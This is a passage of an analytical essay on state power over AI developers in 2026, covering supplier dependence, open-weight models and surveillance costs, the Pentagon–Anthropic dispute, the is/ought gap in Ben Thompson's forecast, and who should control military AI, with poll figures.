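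Even heavy spending does not quickly make a country independent in AI. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, the usual scale for leading developers, costs $3 billion to $5 billion. Such a cluster would need at least 130 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, uses about 5. DeepMind, a leading laboratory, began in Britain, but Google's parent company owns it. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, yet it relies on American chips and had to accept American conditions, including limits on cooperation with China.

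Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise dependent states to take cheaper measures. For tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, a government can run open-weight or licensed models on its own computers for sensitive work. It can also keep two outside suppliers, preferably in different countries, and bargain for guarantees of access. Some dependent states have considerable leverage. The Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and American developers want foreign customers.

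The June order lasted less than three weeks, and Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case. But a supplier can lose its customers' trust without cutting them off for long. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the order with satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS to others in a crisis, and even its European allies spent billions on their own system, Galileo.

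### When anyone can run a copy

The cheaper plan depends on open-weight models, and a developer that publishes its weights gives up most of its control. It can forbid surveillance in the licence, but it cannot see what people use their copies for, block a request or end anyone's access. The copies still refuse the requests they were trained to refuse, but a skilled user can remove this behaviour with further training.

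The developer's government loses control too. If Fable had been an open-weight model, Lutnick could have told Anthropic to stop distributing it, but copies people had already downloaded would have kept working. China's proposed rules reflect this limit. They exempt AI technology that is already public, as Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026) reported, and would grant new open releases a licence almost automatically.

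A government's best chance to control an open model comes before its release. According to Webster (2026) in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, China could stop its companies from publishing weights, but it has so far let them publish very capable ones. He thinks the releases spread Chinese technology around the world, bring attention to start-ups that lack the chips to serve many users, and undercut expensive American models. A serious cyber threat to Chinese interests could lead the government to reconsider.

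Publishing weights also lets a state use a model without involving its developer. The Cairo Review essay found no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories were deeply involved with the country's military industry. Singh and Reuel cite reports that DeepSeek's technology is part of surveillance systems that serve China's security services and military. Both could be true, since an army can download DeepSeek's public weights.

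The largest open models are hard to run, however. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Most people will use a model of that size through a cloud provider, which can check their identity, record their requests and limit their use. Governments can pressure those providers, as they do developers. In July, the United States was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Such rules would bind American companies and perhaps allied ones, but would hardly affect an adversary with its own computers.

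### Does copying help governments?

Patel thinks a government would get its way even more easily if many organisations had the technology than it would with only three leading companies, which some people worry are easy to bully. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, he expects open models to be good enough for mass surveillance by 2028 at the latest, so a government refused by the leading developers could download one.

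Grogan goes further, arguing that open weights suit a government best because no supplier can withdraw them or object to their use. His example is gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, which an agency can adapt on a classified network without dealing with OpenAI. In a June 2026 memorandum, the president told American national-security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from a range of suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

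But an open model gets round a refusal only if it can do the job well enough. gpt-oss had been available for six months when Hegseth issued his ultimatum, and the Pentagon still took until October to replace Claude. In July, British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 took full control of the target software in none of 41 hacking tasks, while the best closed models did so in about 20. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards. For hard cyber operations, a refusal by the leading developers would still have mattered in mid-2026.

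Watching ordinary camera footage is much easier. Patel's estimate of $30 billion a year for America's 100 million security cameras assumes one frame every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera a year. It also assumes that each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which models process text and images, and that an adequate open model costs 10 cents per million tokens:

100 million cameras × 3.15 million frames × 1,000 tokens × $0.10 per million tokens ≈ $31.5 billion a year

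His figure is therefore a fair rounding. The cost is $315 per camera, and the total is about 6% of what the Pentagon committed to unclassified contracts in the 2025 fiscal year.

If prices fall tenfold every year, as he expects, the cost would be about $3 million in 2030. That rate is the least certain part of the estimate. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research showing that better algorithms halve the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold improvement a year, before counting better chips. The research covers training, so it is only a rough guide to the price of running a model. But even if prices fell only threefold a year, the cost in 2030 would be about $390 million, which the federal government could easily afford.

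The estimate covers only the price of feeding images into a model. Many cameras belong to shops and households, and the government would need legal access to the footage, a live connection and somewhere to store the results. Having the model write descriptions would cost extra. Checking once a second instead of once every ten seconds would raise the estimate to $315 billion at today's prices.

Mistakes would also be a problem, because one false alarm per million frames would produce about 860,000 a day, far more than people could investigate properly.

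But a government doesn't need every camera. At the same price, it could now watch a million well-placed ones for $315 million a year. So the cost of the model probably won't protect people from this kind of surveillance for long. The harder obstacles are getting the footage and acting on the results, and both depend largely on what the law allows.

The opposing view is that wide access keeps power from concentrating in a few hands. On 24 July 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral published a joint statement in favour of open weights. They argued that defenders need models as good as those attackers have, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. That week, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite about Chinese open models to officials in Washington. Both sides had a commercial interest, since OpenAI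 and Anthropic sell closed models and several signatories release open models or sell the chips that run them.

Singh and Reuel suggest that AI tools could also help people living under censorship get round state propaganda. Webster doubts that this would threaten the government in China. People there must prove their identity to use the large platforms, and officials monitor what they write, so an open model does not give a dissident a safe way to reach other people. Chinese models also come with some political restrictions built in.

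Patel doesn't expect citizens to be able to use AI to check their government as effectively as it can use AI to watch them, though he had hoped they could. He thinks AI multiplies whatever power people already have, and a government already has the police and the army. His argument is persuasive for surveillance, but wide access is a better check on those whose power comes from withholding AI, such as a developer with a veto or a foreign government with an export order. A dependent state is safer from both if it has stored a good model on its own computers, but this may not make its citizens any safer from the state.

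### States and companies as partners

Most of these arguments treat the state and the developer as opponents. Singh and Reuel think this misses much of what happens, because each side can also make the other stronger. They sort the relationship into four kinds of effect and give a case for each:

- A state strengthens companies: the Trump administration removed rules and promoted Stargate.
- A state weakens companies: the EU imposed costly obligations on them.
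- A company strengthens a state: DeepSeek gave China a national success and technology for hundreds of products and government services.
- A company weakens a state: foreign agents used Meta's platforms to interfere in American elections, and Russians used them to spread news their government wanted to suppress.

In the first and third cases, neither side had to defeat the other to get what it wanted. DeepSeek's engineers decided what the model could do, Chinese rules limited the answers it could give, and officials and businesses decided where to use it, so none of them alone determined how it was used.

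The framework has limits, some of which Singh and Reuel acknowledge. It doesn't measure how much power anyone gains or loses, covers only a few large powers, and relies mainly on events from 2023 to 2025, before the American government's clashes with Anthropic. Cases of cooperation also reveal little about who would win a serious disagreement.

Cooperation can still affect a later disagreement. Singh and Reuel warn that a state that uses a company's technology to increase its power may come to depend on it. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it was about to fight a war using Claude, which it had adopted willingly and could not yet replace.

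## Does expecting state control give a reason to accept it?

In an essay in March 2026, Ben Thompson predicted that the American government would destroy Anthropic or remove its chief executive unless the company accepted a subordinate position. Many readers took this as a defence of the government. Thompson said on TBPN that the essay was "not a normative article", that he wished he had included that caveat, and that he did not at all like how events were going. About three weeks later, Rob Wiblin replied that the essay "slips from attempting to describe reality into a prescription" of how people should react to it.

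If Wiblin is right, readers may have accepted a conclusion about what Anthropic owed the government based on evidence about what the government could do to the company.

### What Thompson wrote

Several passages in Stratechery support Thompson's account of himself. He wrote that he did not want Anthropic destroyed and called Hegseth's ban an extreme measure. He also distinguished his argument from the case for democratic oversight, calling his own "much more basic and brutal". When he described a choice between submission and destruction, he was saying what the government will do, and he expressed no approval of it.

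Other passages support Wiblin. Thompson wrote that Anthropic's insistence on control was "fundamentally misaligned with reality", and he ended with "Anthropic needs to align itself with that reality." He sided with Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, who had argued that elected leaders rather than company executives should control the military. Thompson wrote that cheering for an unelected executive to make these decisions would lead to a more despotic future. Later in the TBPN interview, he referred to "my prescription" that Anthropic give in.

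Wiblin was therefore right that the essay goes beyond prediction. He was less fair in saying that Thompson was literally arguing that "possessing overwhelming might can make your actions right". Thompson did write "might makes right", but mainly as a comment on international law. A person can believe that power settles disputes between states and still think the stronger state behaved badly. Separately, Thompson preferred the government to Amodei because voters can remove a president.

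The phrase was still a poor choice. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?*, a blog post that called the essay "an argument dressed up as analysis", quotes the writer Edgar Temam, who wrote that people commonly take the phrase to mean that the strong are right to dominate the weak, and generally regard this as a statement of injustice. Thompson used the phrase again near the end of the essay, where he was plainly giving his own preferences and explaining why he would rather not trust Amodei with humanity's future.

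Some readers found a moral position in the passage about submission or destruction. Nilay Patel, the editor of the technology site The Verge, condemned it as "a full-throated case for fascism". The technology blogger John Gruber (2026) quoted the same lines and Patel's verdict, but defended them as "the case against corporatocracy", meaning rule by companies. The passage makes neither case, although Thompson expressed something close to Gruber's view elsewhere in the essay.

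### One sentence, three claims

"Anthropic needs to align itself with that reality" can mean at least three things, because "needs to" is ambiguous.

Read as a prediction, the claim is that the government will force Anthropic to give way. Events can prove this false. By December 2026, Anthropic had accepted stricter safeguards to get its models back on sale, but it had not signed the "all lawful uses" clause, and it still existed under the same chief executive.

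As a prudential claim, the argument for accepting state control is that giving way would serve Anthropic's own ends better than resisting. Whether that is true depends on what the government will do and what Anthropic wants. Signing away the right to object might be wise if Anthropic mainly wants revenue, but it seems a poor choice if Anthropic mainly wants to keep its model out of mass surveillance.

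The normative claim is that Anthropic has a duty to give way to the government. Establishing that duty requires an argument about who has the right to decide how powerful AI is used, which evidence of the government's strength cannot provide.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. A shopkeeper facing a protection racket will probably pay, and may be wise to, but the gang has no right to the money. A witness to a murder may have a duty to testify even if testifying is dangerous and most people in that position stay silent.

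Separating Thompson's forecast from his normative view also helps in judging objections. Birchtree accused him of inconsistency because he had been outraged when Biden administration staff sent Twitter links to posts they thought broke its rules, yet he now wanted a company to accept far heavier pressure from Trump's officials. Thompson said his point applied to any politician. If the accusation is fair, it damages his normative view, since a principle about governments and companies should apply to both administrations. It doesn't weaken his forecast, because a biased observer can still predict correctly.

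### What would link the forecast to a duty?

David Hume made the general point in 1740, in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. Writers often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, he observed, without explaining the step. "The state will win" does not entail "the state should win" or "resistance is wrong". To get there, someone has to add a premise, and at least four are available:

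- Resistance is futile, and nobody should make a futile effort.
- Resistance will make things worse, and people should not make things worse.
- Nobody has a duty to do the impossible.
- The state has a legitimate claim to decide, and companies should respect it.

Futility is hard to establish, because it requires evidence that resisting changes nothing that matters. A company can lose the main argument and still affect the terms, the timing or what the public knows. Dorf on Law's *Thanks to Anthropic for Exposing the Trump/Hegseth Plans for Mass Surveillance* (2026) credited Anthropic's refusal with informing the public. According to the post, a contract for "any lawful purpose" arguably already excludes mass surveillance, which is unlawful, and autonomous weapons, which would probably violate international law for now. On that reasoning, the public learned something from how hard the Pentagon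 fought against the two exceptions, and would have learned it whoever won.

Even if resisting state control were completely futile, that would permit a developer to stop resisting but would not require it to. People sometimes refuse to take part in something they cannot prevent, and few would call that wrong.

The claim that resistance makes things worse depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had signed. Thompson told TBPN that companies imposing restrictions on their own were inviting very bad outcomes for themselves, even if the restrictions were good. Resistance might also harm others if the Pentagon replaced a cautious supplier with a careless one. But OpenAI, the replacement, kept more technical control over its models than Anthropic had, so it isn't obvious that it was less careful. Yielding also has bad effects, because officials learn that threats work.

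Philosophers usually shorten the premise about impossibility to "ought implies can". *AI vs. the pentagon*, a newsletter essay, described Trump and Hegseth as petty and personal, and asked whether, given this, American executives "still have any choice". Amodei probably could not have stopped the Pentagon from using some company's AI for surveillance, so he had no duty to stop it. But he could refuse to sign, and did, so he had a choice, though an expensive one. The threat of a large enough loss can excuse a company for giving in, and most people would forgive one that did so to avoid ruin, but it doesn't follow that holding out is wrong.

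Only the premise about legitimacy would give developers a real duty to yield, and that duty would not depend on the forecast of state control. If an elected government has the right to decide how powerful AI is used, a developer should defer to it even if it is too weak to force the developer to comply. Strength alone does not give a government that right. The relevant evidence is about elections, laws and the limits of an official's authority. An argument for deferring to Congress is therefore different from an argument for deferring to Hegseth. Gruber and Birchtree, who disagreed about the essay, both complained that Congress was absent from the dispute.

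Amodei had already accepted much of the government's claim. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He refused only to supply his product for two uses. He and the government still disagreed about whether authority over military decisions includes a right to a supplier's product on whatever terms the military wants.

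### Was Anthropic naive?

Prudential advice combines a forecast with someone's aims. "A developer should yield because it will lose" is advice of this kind, and the accusation that Anthropic was naive is based on it.

Thompson's complaint was older than the Pentagon dispute. He told TBPN that people around Anthropic failed to grapple with "a world of guns", and his main example was Taiwan. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, about 70 miles from the Chinese coast. Amodei wants to stop China from getting such chips. Thompson saw the direct benefit but asked how China would respond. As long as China depends on TSMC, it has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone. If the United States cuts China off and then builds extremely powerful AI with TSMC's chips, bombing the factories might become China's best move. Thompson admitted that he was biased, having lived in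 Taiwan for nearly two decades, and that his own policy would help China develop autonomous weapons sooner. But he thought Amodei had not given enough thought to how people with weapons would respond.

That is a reasonable thing to ask of anyone making plans about a powerful technology, but it fits the February refusal less well. Amodei listed both of Hegseth's threats in his statement refusing, so he expected the retaliation and accepted the risk. He may have underestimated it, because Hegseth had not threatened in advance to make every military contractor boycott the company.

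Thompson returned to the theme in June, after the export order. Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, a page that collects his articles on the subject, summarizes his view as "The administration is very likely wrong about Fable, but that is ultimately Anthropic's responsibility." This is sensible advice if "responsibility" means that Anthropic should have planned for officials who misunderstand its technology. If it means that Anthropic is to blame for the officials' mistake, the claim needs more support than the fact that the mistake was predictable.

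In March, he himself advised Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance. When one of the TBPN hosts suggested that Anthropic could campaign for such a law, he called that the ideal process, though he understood why people doubted that Congress would act. He also admitted that if Anthropic gave in, the National Security Agency could exploit "massive loopholes" to watch Americans, which he thought was bad. "They both suck," he said of the two sides. "Choose one." He was judging which of two bad outcomes was worse for the country, as well as advising Anthropic on its own interests.

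Advice to yield can be wrong even if the forecast behind it is right. Suppose a developer scores every outcome by how much it harms the developer's own aims. Yielding costs 10. Fighting and losing costs 12, and fighting and winning costs 3. Fighting also brings gains worth 4 whoever wins, such as loyal staff or better-informed voters. With a 90% chance of losing, the expected cost of fighting is:

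(0.9 × 12) + (0.1 × 3) − 4 = 7.1

The expected cost of fighting is less than 10, the cost of yielding, so the developer should fight even though it will very probably lose. If losing cost 20 instead of 12, the expected cost of fighting would rise to 14.3 and the developer should yield. The numbers are invented, but they show that the chance of losing is a poor guide to whether to fight unless the developer also knows how bad losing would be.

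Thompson predicted that the government would replace a developer that refused its terms, and that the developer would be ruined. The prospect of ruin was the main reason surrender looked wise. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but kept growing, partly because a court suspended the harshest measures. A forecast that the government will replace the developer but not ruin it is more accurate about 2026, but gives a much weaker reason to sign.

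Wiblin called resisting "a risky path to choose, perhaps, but not necessarily a stupid one", and thought it had already achieved something by late March. He estimated, without giving a source, that about 90% of the technology industry had come to oppose using the designation in this way. He named OpenAI and Microsoft among those supporting Anthropic's case, and thought surveillance and fully autonomous weapons had become even more controversial in Silicon Valley. He expected a court to step in, and thought a win would protect the whole industry from similar pressure.

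He recorded this the day before Judge Lin granted the injunction, and in August she ruled for Anthropic. But a precedent can also go against the company that seeks it. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the appeals court's September decision, if it stands, leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If Anthropic had signed in February, the judges would have had no reason to write that opinion. Morse expects the full court to rehear the case, so it is still unclear which precedent the refusal will set.

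Anthropic's survival is strong evidence against the charge that refusing was foolish, but other developers could still end up with less legal protection than before.

### Predictions that help to come true

A prediction can change the behaviour it describes. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example in 1948, when he coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". In his example, a sound bank fails because its customers hear that it is failing and rush to withdraw their money. Each customer acts sensibly, given what the others are doing.

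Something similar happened to Anthropic in March. Hegseth's ban had no legal force, but it scared customers, and their reaction did some of the damage that a valid ban would have done. Lin's injunction gave customers a reason to expect the ban to fail.

Developers face the same problem when they decide whether to accept the Pentagon's terms. They cannot safely agree on an answer, so each has to guess what the others will do. Suppose five developers all dislike the "all lawful uses" clause. Each will refuse the clause only if it expects at least two others to refuse, because officials can punish one company more easily than three. All five will sign if they expect the others to sign and refuse if they expect the others to refuse, even though the law, the government's strength and the companies' preferences are the same in both cases.

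A single developer that refuses regardless does not change the result, because the other four each see only one refusal and sign. If two refuse regardless, the remaining three each see two refusals and also refuse. An analyst who persuades all five that the state always wins could help make that true.

Thompson hoped to influence people, and told TBPN that he had kept the essay public so that Anthropic and people associated with it would read it. The blogger Manton Reece (2026) later named Thompson as one of the two people who had most shaped his thinking about the company. This is evidence that the essay reached people, but it doesn't show that any executive signed a contract because of it.

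Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* argued that every American company should be protesting loudly about the threatened designation, and that any that kept quiet was "too scared they'll be next". Several companies did protest, including OpenAI, but OpenAI still accepted the Pentagon's main clause. Before the designation, Transformer's *The DoD fight is about much more than Anthropic* asked whether Google and OpenAI were prepared to enable mass state surveillance. By May both had agreements with the Pentagon. Fear of the government may be part of the reason, but the companies may also have wanted the business, agreed with the Pentagon or trusted their own safeguards. Their public statements don't make clear which.

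One test of a forecast of state control is whether it would still come true if nobody believed it. The Pentagon could cancel a contract whatever anyone expected, but it could not count on every leading developer to sign, because that depends partly on what each thinks the others will do. A small company can take its rivals' choices as given. A leading developer has less excuse for saying "everyone will give in, so we should too", because its own decision strongly affects whether everyone does.

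Officials also read forecasts, and if they come to believe that AI companies are building rival centres of power, they have more reason to act against the companies early, even if the companies had no such plan. But a warning can also prevent what it describes. Thompson's essay would have done so if it had alarmed Congress into passing the surveillance law he wanted, because the Pentagon and Anthropic would then have had less to fight about.

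### The opposite mistake

It is equally wrong to conclude that refusal will work because companies should be free to refuse. A right to refuse protects a company's decision about its own product, but the customer can still turn to other suppliers. *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, points out that the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, so it would have had options even if no big technology company had been willing to sell to it. Those models were not good enough for every task, but the Pentagon also had commercial alternatives.

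Whether the refusal worked depends on what Anthropic was trying to do. Anthropic avoided consenting to the two uses, but it was still punished, and the Pentagon remained free to look elsewhere for AI without its restrictions. The forecast that the refusal will prevent mass surveillance is therefore a weak defense of it. The refusal can also be defended on the ground that a company may decline to take part. The Pentagon's success in finding other suppliers is no objection to that defense, which does not depend on a forecast.

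*Anthropic and the Pentagon* also called Amodei's stance "primarily posturing", because Anthropic had known what it was getting into when it made its deals with Palantir and the Pentagon. Those deals are not good evidence of hypocrisy, because Amodei had not claimed to oppose military work and supported most of it. A refusal can also be sincere even if others will do the work. A doctor who declines to take part in an execution usually knows that the prison will find someone else.

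Sympathy for Anthropic can lead to a different mistake. A reader who replied to Wiblin (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that many people there had become "increasingly uncritical supporters of Anthropic" just because it was standing up to an obviously bad actor. The government can treat a company unlawfully without the company deserving the power it wants. In June Thompson wrote, in a passage Reece quoted, that Anthropic's leadership "effectively wants to have power over everything and everyone". He inferred this from his belief that the company thinks only it should develop leading models, and from its forecasts that AI will be able to do all economic activity. That is a large inference to draw from a belief about safety and a forecast about the economy. But Hegseth's conduct is no evidence against it either, and people can doubt that Amodei should have so much say over AI and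 still think the Pentagon was wrong to punish him.

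## Who ought to decide?

People who think the state has the right to decide how powerful AI is used usually start with elections.

### The case for elected leaders

Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. For this reason, Palmer Luckey, whose company Anduril makes weapons for the Pentagon, thinks control of military AI belongs "in the hands of the people", acting through the leaders they elect (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He said that anyone who wants a defence company to go beyond the law in choosing its customers wants a "corporatocracy", and that he would apply the same rule under any president. Gruber (2026) also thought that elected leaders, not contractors' chief executives, should set defence policy.

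Contract terms that look like simple safety rules can require many policy decisions. Wiblin recounts Luckey's example of a term that forbids the military to target innocent civilians. Few people would object to the principle, but someone has to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. Similarly, someone has to decide whether Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons covers purely defensive ones, such as an interceptor that may have to fire at an incoming missile before any human can approve the shot. A supplier with a say in that decision influences how the country defends itself.

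Dean Ball accepted much of this, although he saw the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as an attack on private property. Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* quotes an essay in which Ball wrote that Anthropic's terms felt more like policy constraints than technical ones. He thought private firms probably should not try to set such terms, and the military probably should not agree to them.

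A military also needs its equipment to keep working. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Patel imagined Elon Musk supplying Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to a Democratic administration while reserving the right to cancel if he decided that the military was using it in a war Congress had not authorised. Musk would then judge whether the war was lawful, and soldiers could lose their communications in the middle of it, even though the condition sounds reasonable because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. People who like Anthropic's restrictions because they distrust Hegseth should ask whether they would give the same power to an executive they distrust.

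The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry*, from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, extends the argument well beyond the armed forces. It argues that a state has a legitimacy that a company cannot have, because companies exist to compete and make money for investors, while a state exists to serve all its people and, if it is democratic, answers to them. The article also criticises the Pentagon's approach, in which companies make AI and the government decides how to use what it buys. It accepts that this is defensible for now, but argues that AI will soon matter too much for governments to act only as customers and occasional regulators.

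Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion and a friend of Amodei's, argued that a state cannot make laws or protect anyone if a private group can defeat it, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. If AI becomes as powerful as a nuclear bomb, he said, no company should have full control over it. His argument supports limiting what any company may build or keep, but it does little to justify making Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", because a developer that signs the clause still has the model.

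### Where accountability is weak

Emil Michael's version of the democratic argument relied on Congress. Lawfare quotes him calling Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and saying that no company would dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". This would be more convincing if Congress had considered AI analysis of commercially bought data and approved it. In 2024 the House passed a bill to stop agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never voted on it. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, that kind of silence counts as permission, which leaves the decision to the executive branch.

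Elections also work badly as a check on things voters don't know about. Congress ended the National Security Agency's abusive bulk collection of phone records in 2015, but only because Edward Snowden, a contractor, had leaked its existence in 2013. Patel adds that no government will call its own programme "mass surveillance", so a promise not to carry out mass surveillance means little unless someone defines the term.

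Even a government that follows the law may be able to do things legislators never expected. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball told the political scientist Mounk that under the relevant national-security laws, analysing data the government has bought does not count as surveillance. Agencies used to leave most people alone because of the cost, and none would have paid an analyst to follow Ball and his family. If agencies can use millions of AI agents as analysts, following one more person will cost almost nothing. Mounk concluded that the laws would no longer achieve their purpose, even though nobody had changed them.

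Patel overstates the gap when he writes that Americans have no constitutional protection for data they share with a bank, phone company or email provider. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. But the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in 2021 that it did not think the ruling applied to data it bought, which is the kind of generous reading Patel worries about.

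The Pentagon may have wanted to use this freedom. R Street's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* recounts an Axios report that an under secretary was offering Anthropic a deal by phone while Hegseth was posting about the designation. According to one source, the deal would have let the government collect and analyse Americans' locations, web browsing and financial information. Michael said he had no plans for mass surveillance. Both accounts could be true if officials did not regard this collection and analysis as mass surveillance.

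Most of the people an American intelligence agency might watch cannot vote in American elections. In *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans*, Irion objected that if the limits cover only domestic surveillance, everyone else becomes a legitimate target. This weakens the claim that the Pentagon is accountable for its surveillance, but Anthropic's restriction did not protect foreigners either.

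### The right to refuse

Wiblin agreed with Luckey that the public should choose its leaders and that those leaders should make national security decisions. But he denied that private individuals must therefore supply their labour and products for any purpose, on whatever terms the government sets. Patel likewise denied that people have a duty to help an elected leader violate citizens' rights or punish them for political reasons. He thought free societies wanted to beat China in AI so that they could defend themselves against a state that lets nobody refuse its demands.

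Luckey said he follows the government's decisions about whom he "can and cannot sell to". Companies routinely accept that a government can forbid a sale, as it does through export controls. Requiring a company to sell demands much more, because it forces people to take part in something they may think is wrong.

Luckey's main example was Google, which pulled out in 2018 from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing drone footage with AI, after thousands of employees protested. He said that such refusals would give Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president. But Google had decided only what its own staff would work on, not what the military would do. The Pentagon carried on with Maven without Google, and in 2026 it used the system that grew out of the project in the war with Iran.

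A supplier has a weaker case for refusing work that nobody else can do, because it would then be deciding for the whole country. The law already overrides some refusals. American hospitals with emergency departments generally have to treat emergency patients who cannot pay, and phone companies have to help with court-ordered wiretaps. Legislators wrote these duties in advance, applied them to every supplier in the same position, and limited them to a particular kind of request. Congress could impose a similar duty on AI developers. Hegseth's ultimatum did not meet that standard, because it applied to one company and covered any lawful use the Pentagon might later think of.

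### Refusing a sale, keeping a veto and shaping a model

Nearly everyone agreed that Anthropic could decline to sell and that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere. Ball thought the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and explained publicly that it would not accept such limits.

Selling a model while keeping a say over its use is harder to defend. The developer takes the money and lets the military come to depend on the model, so withdrawing it later can do harm that refusing to sell it would not have done. Luckey's and Patel's objections are strongest against this arrangement.

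How strong they are depends on who interprets the terms. The Biden administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions, and so at first did the Trump administration, which gives the restrictions some democratic authority. A fixed term that both sides understand the same way is more like a product specification than a veto, but a developer that decides during an operation what "autonomous" means has something much closer to a veto. A contract could avoid this by sending disputes to a court or an agreed arbitrator and requiring long notice before withdrawal. Wiblin says the contract already prevented Anthropic from suddenly cutting off the military.

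Wiblin also suggests that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits because they would restrain a less scrupulous successor. Contracts are a weak restraint, though, because the successor can let them expire and hire someone else.

Luckey seemed to accept that a supplier might get limits of this kind. He said in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026) that somebody could probably have obtained the equivalent of Anthropic's policies by talking about it in the right way and not annoying the wrong people. If so, restrictions on military use are not undemocratic in themselves. He ultimately cared that the chain of command stayed responsible for the use of force.

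A developer exercises yet another kind of power when it chooses the values of a model that millions of people use. Most of those users never negotiated with the developer and may not know what it trained the model to do. A developer's right to turn down customers does not justify this influence over the customers it accepts. They can switch to another model, but switching protects them much less if every leading developer makes similar choices.

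Ball still thinks it would be worse for the government to write these values. He told Mounk that AI models are already a large part of how he expresses himself, so he regards government control over their alignment as a threat to free speech. He compared government ownership of AI to a government that owned every bank and could see and control everything people spent. A company that dominated AI could do some of the same things, but it couldn't arrest people. Neither winning elections nor owning the model is a good claim to this power.

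### What Americans told pollsters

Wiblin cited a poll in reply to the charge that Anthropic was undemocratic, and asked whether it was really democratic to deny people what they wanted. The Economist/YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,563 adult US citizens between 6 and 9 March 2026, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Respondents chose the statement closest to their view:

- AI companies should be allowed to "restrict how their AI tools are used by the military": 44%
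- The military should be free to use AI tools "any way it wants": 25%
- Not sure: 32%.

(The figures add up to 101% because of rounding.) The wording probably helped the companies, because the Pentagon had asked for any *lawful* use. The pollsters also offered no option in which Congress sets the rules.

YouGov (2026) reported that Democrats favoured by 64% to 10% letting companies restrict military use of their AI, while Republicans sided with the military by 47% to 24%. Some respondents were presumably judging Trump and Anthropic more than the general principle, and might answer differently under a Democratic president.

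Other polls with different wording also found more support for the companies. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026), which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation commissioned, 53% of adults said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies should have to give the military full access. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), which included a middle option, 42% of registered voters thought the company should decide, 23% wanted the company and the military to compromise, and 17% thought the military should be able to use any important American technology.

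The agreement between these polls is fair evidence that the public did not want the military to use AI however it chose. It is weaker evidence that people want executives in charge. In Morning Consult's survey, conducted two days before Hegseth's deadline, 56% had heard little or nothing about the dispute. When asked whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, 14% chose AI companies and the same share chose the military. The most common choice was an independent scientific or ethics board, with only 22%.

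### The charge of hypocrisy

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that everyone who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Wiblin, who had spent years calling for more oversight of AI companies, took this personally. He replied that people can support some forms of government control and oppose others. Someone who wants a fire chief to have the power to close streets can still object if the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers.

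He admitted that a tension can remain. A person may believe that cities should make their own planning decisions and still hate what the current mayor decides. People can weigh a fair process against a bad result without hypocrisy, but they should be able to say when the process should take priority.

*The Non-Proliferation Trap*, from the Indian research centre Takshashila, made a better version of the charge. It pointed out that Anthropic and other developers had spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and asking for controls on its spread. If the comparison is right, an elected government has a stronger claim to control AI than a company does. So anyone who has said AI is too dangerous to leave in private hands cannot defend Anthropic just by saying that a private company may do as it likes. They can still object that the clause would have removed two limits on the government without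 putting any new public limits on the company.

The other side has the same problem. Smith noted that many people who had opposed government control of AI now supported it. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* accused investors who had given that reason for supporting Trump of having wanted access and power all along. Ball told Mounk that the administration's view of AI as a fairly normal technology made its treatment of Anthropic more confusing. Officials who expected superintelligence soon would have had a much better reason to reject private control.

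One way to test for hypocrisy is to apply the same standard to a government one likes. People who defended Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to demand reports from developers cannot consistently object to Hegseth's threat merely because he was stretching an old law, but they can object that he threatened to use it against a single company and to force changes in its product.

### Would a regulator abuse its power?

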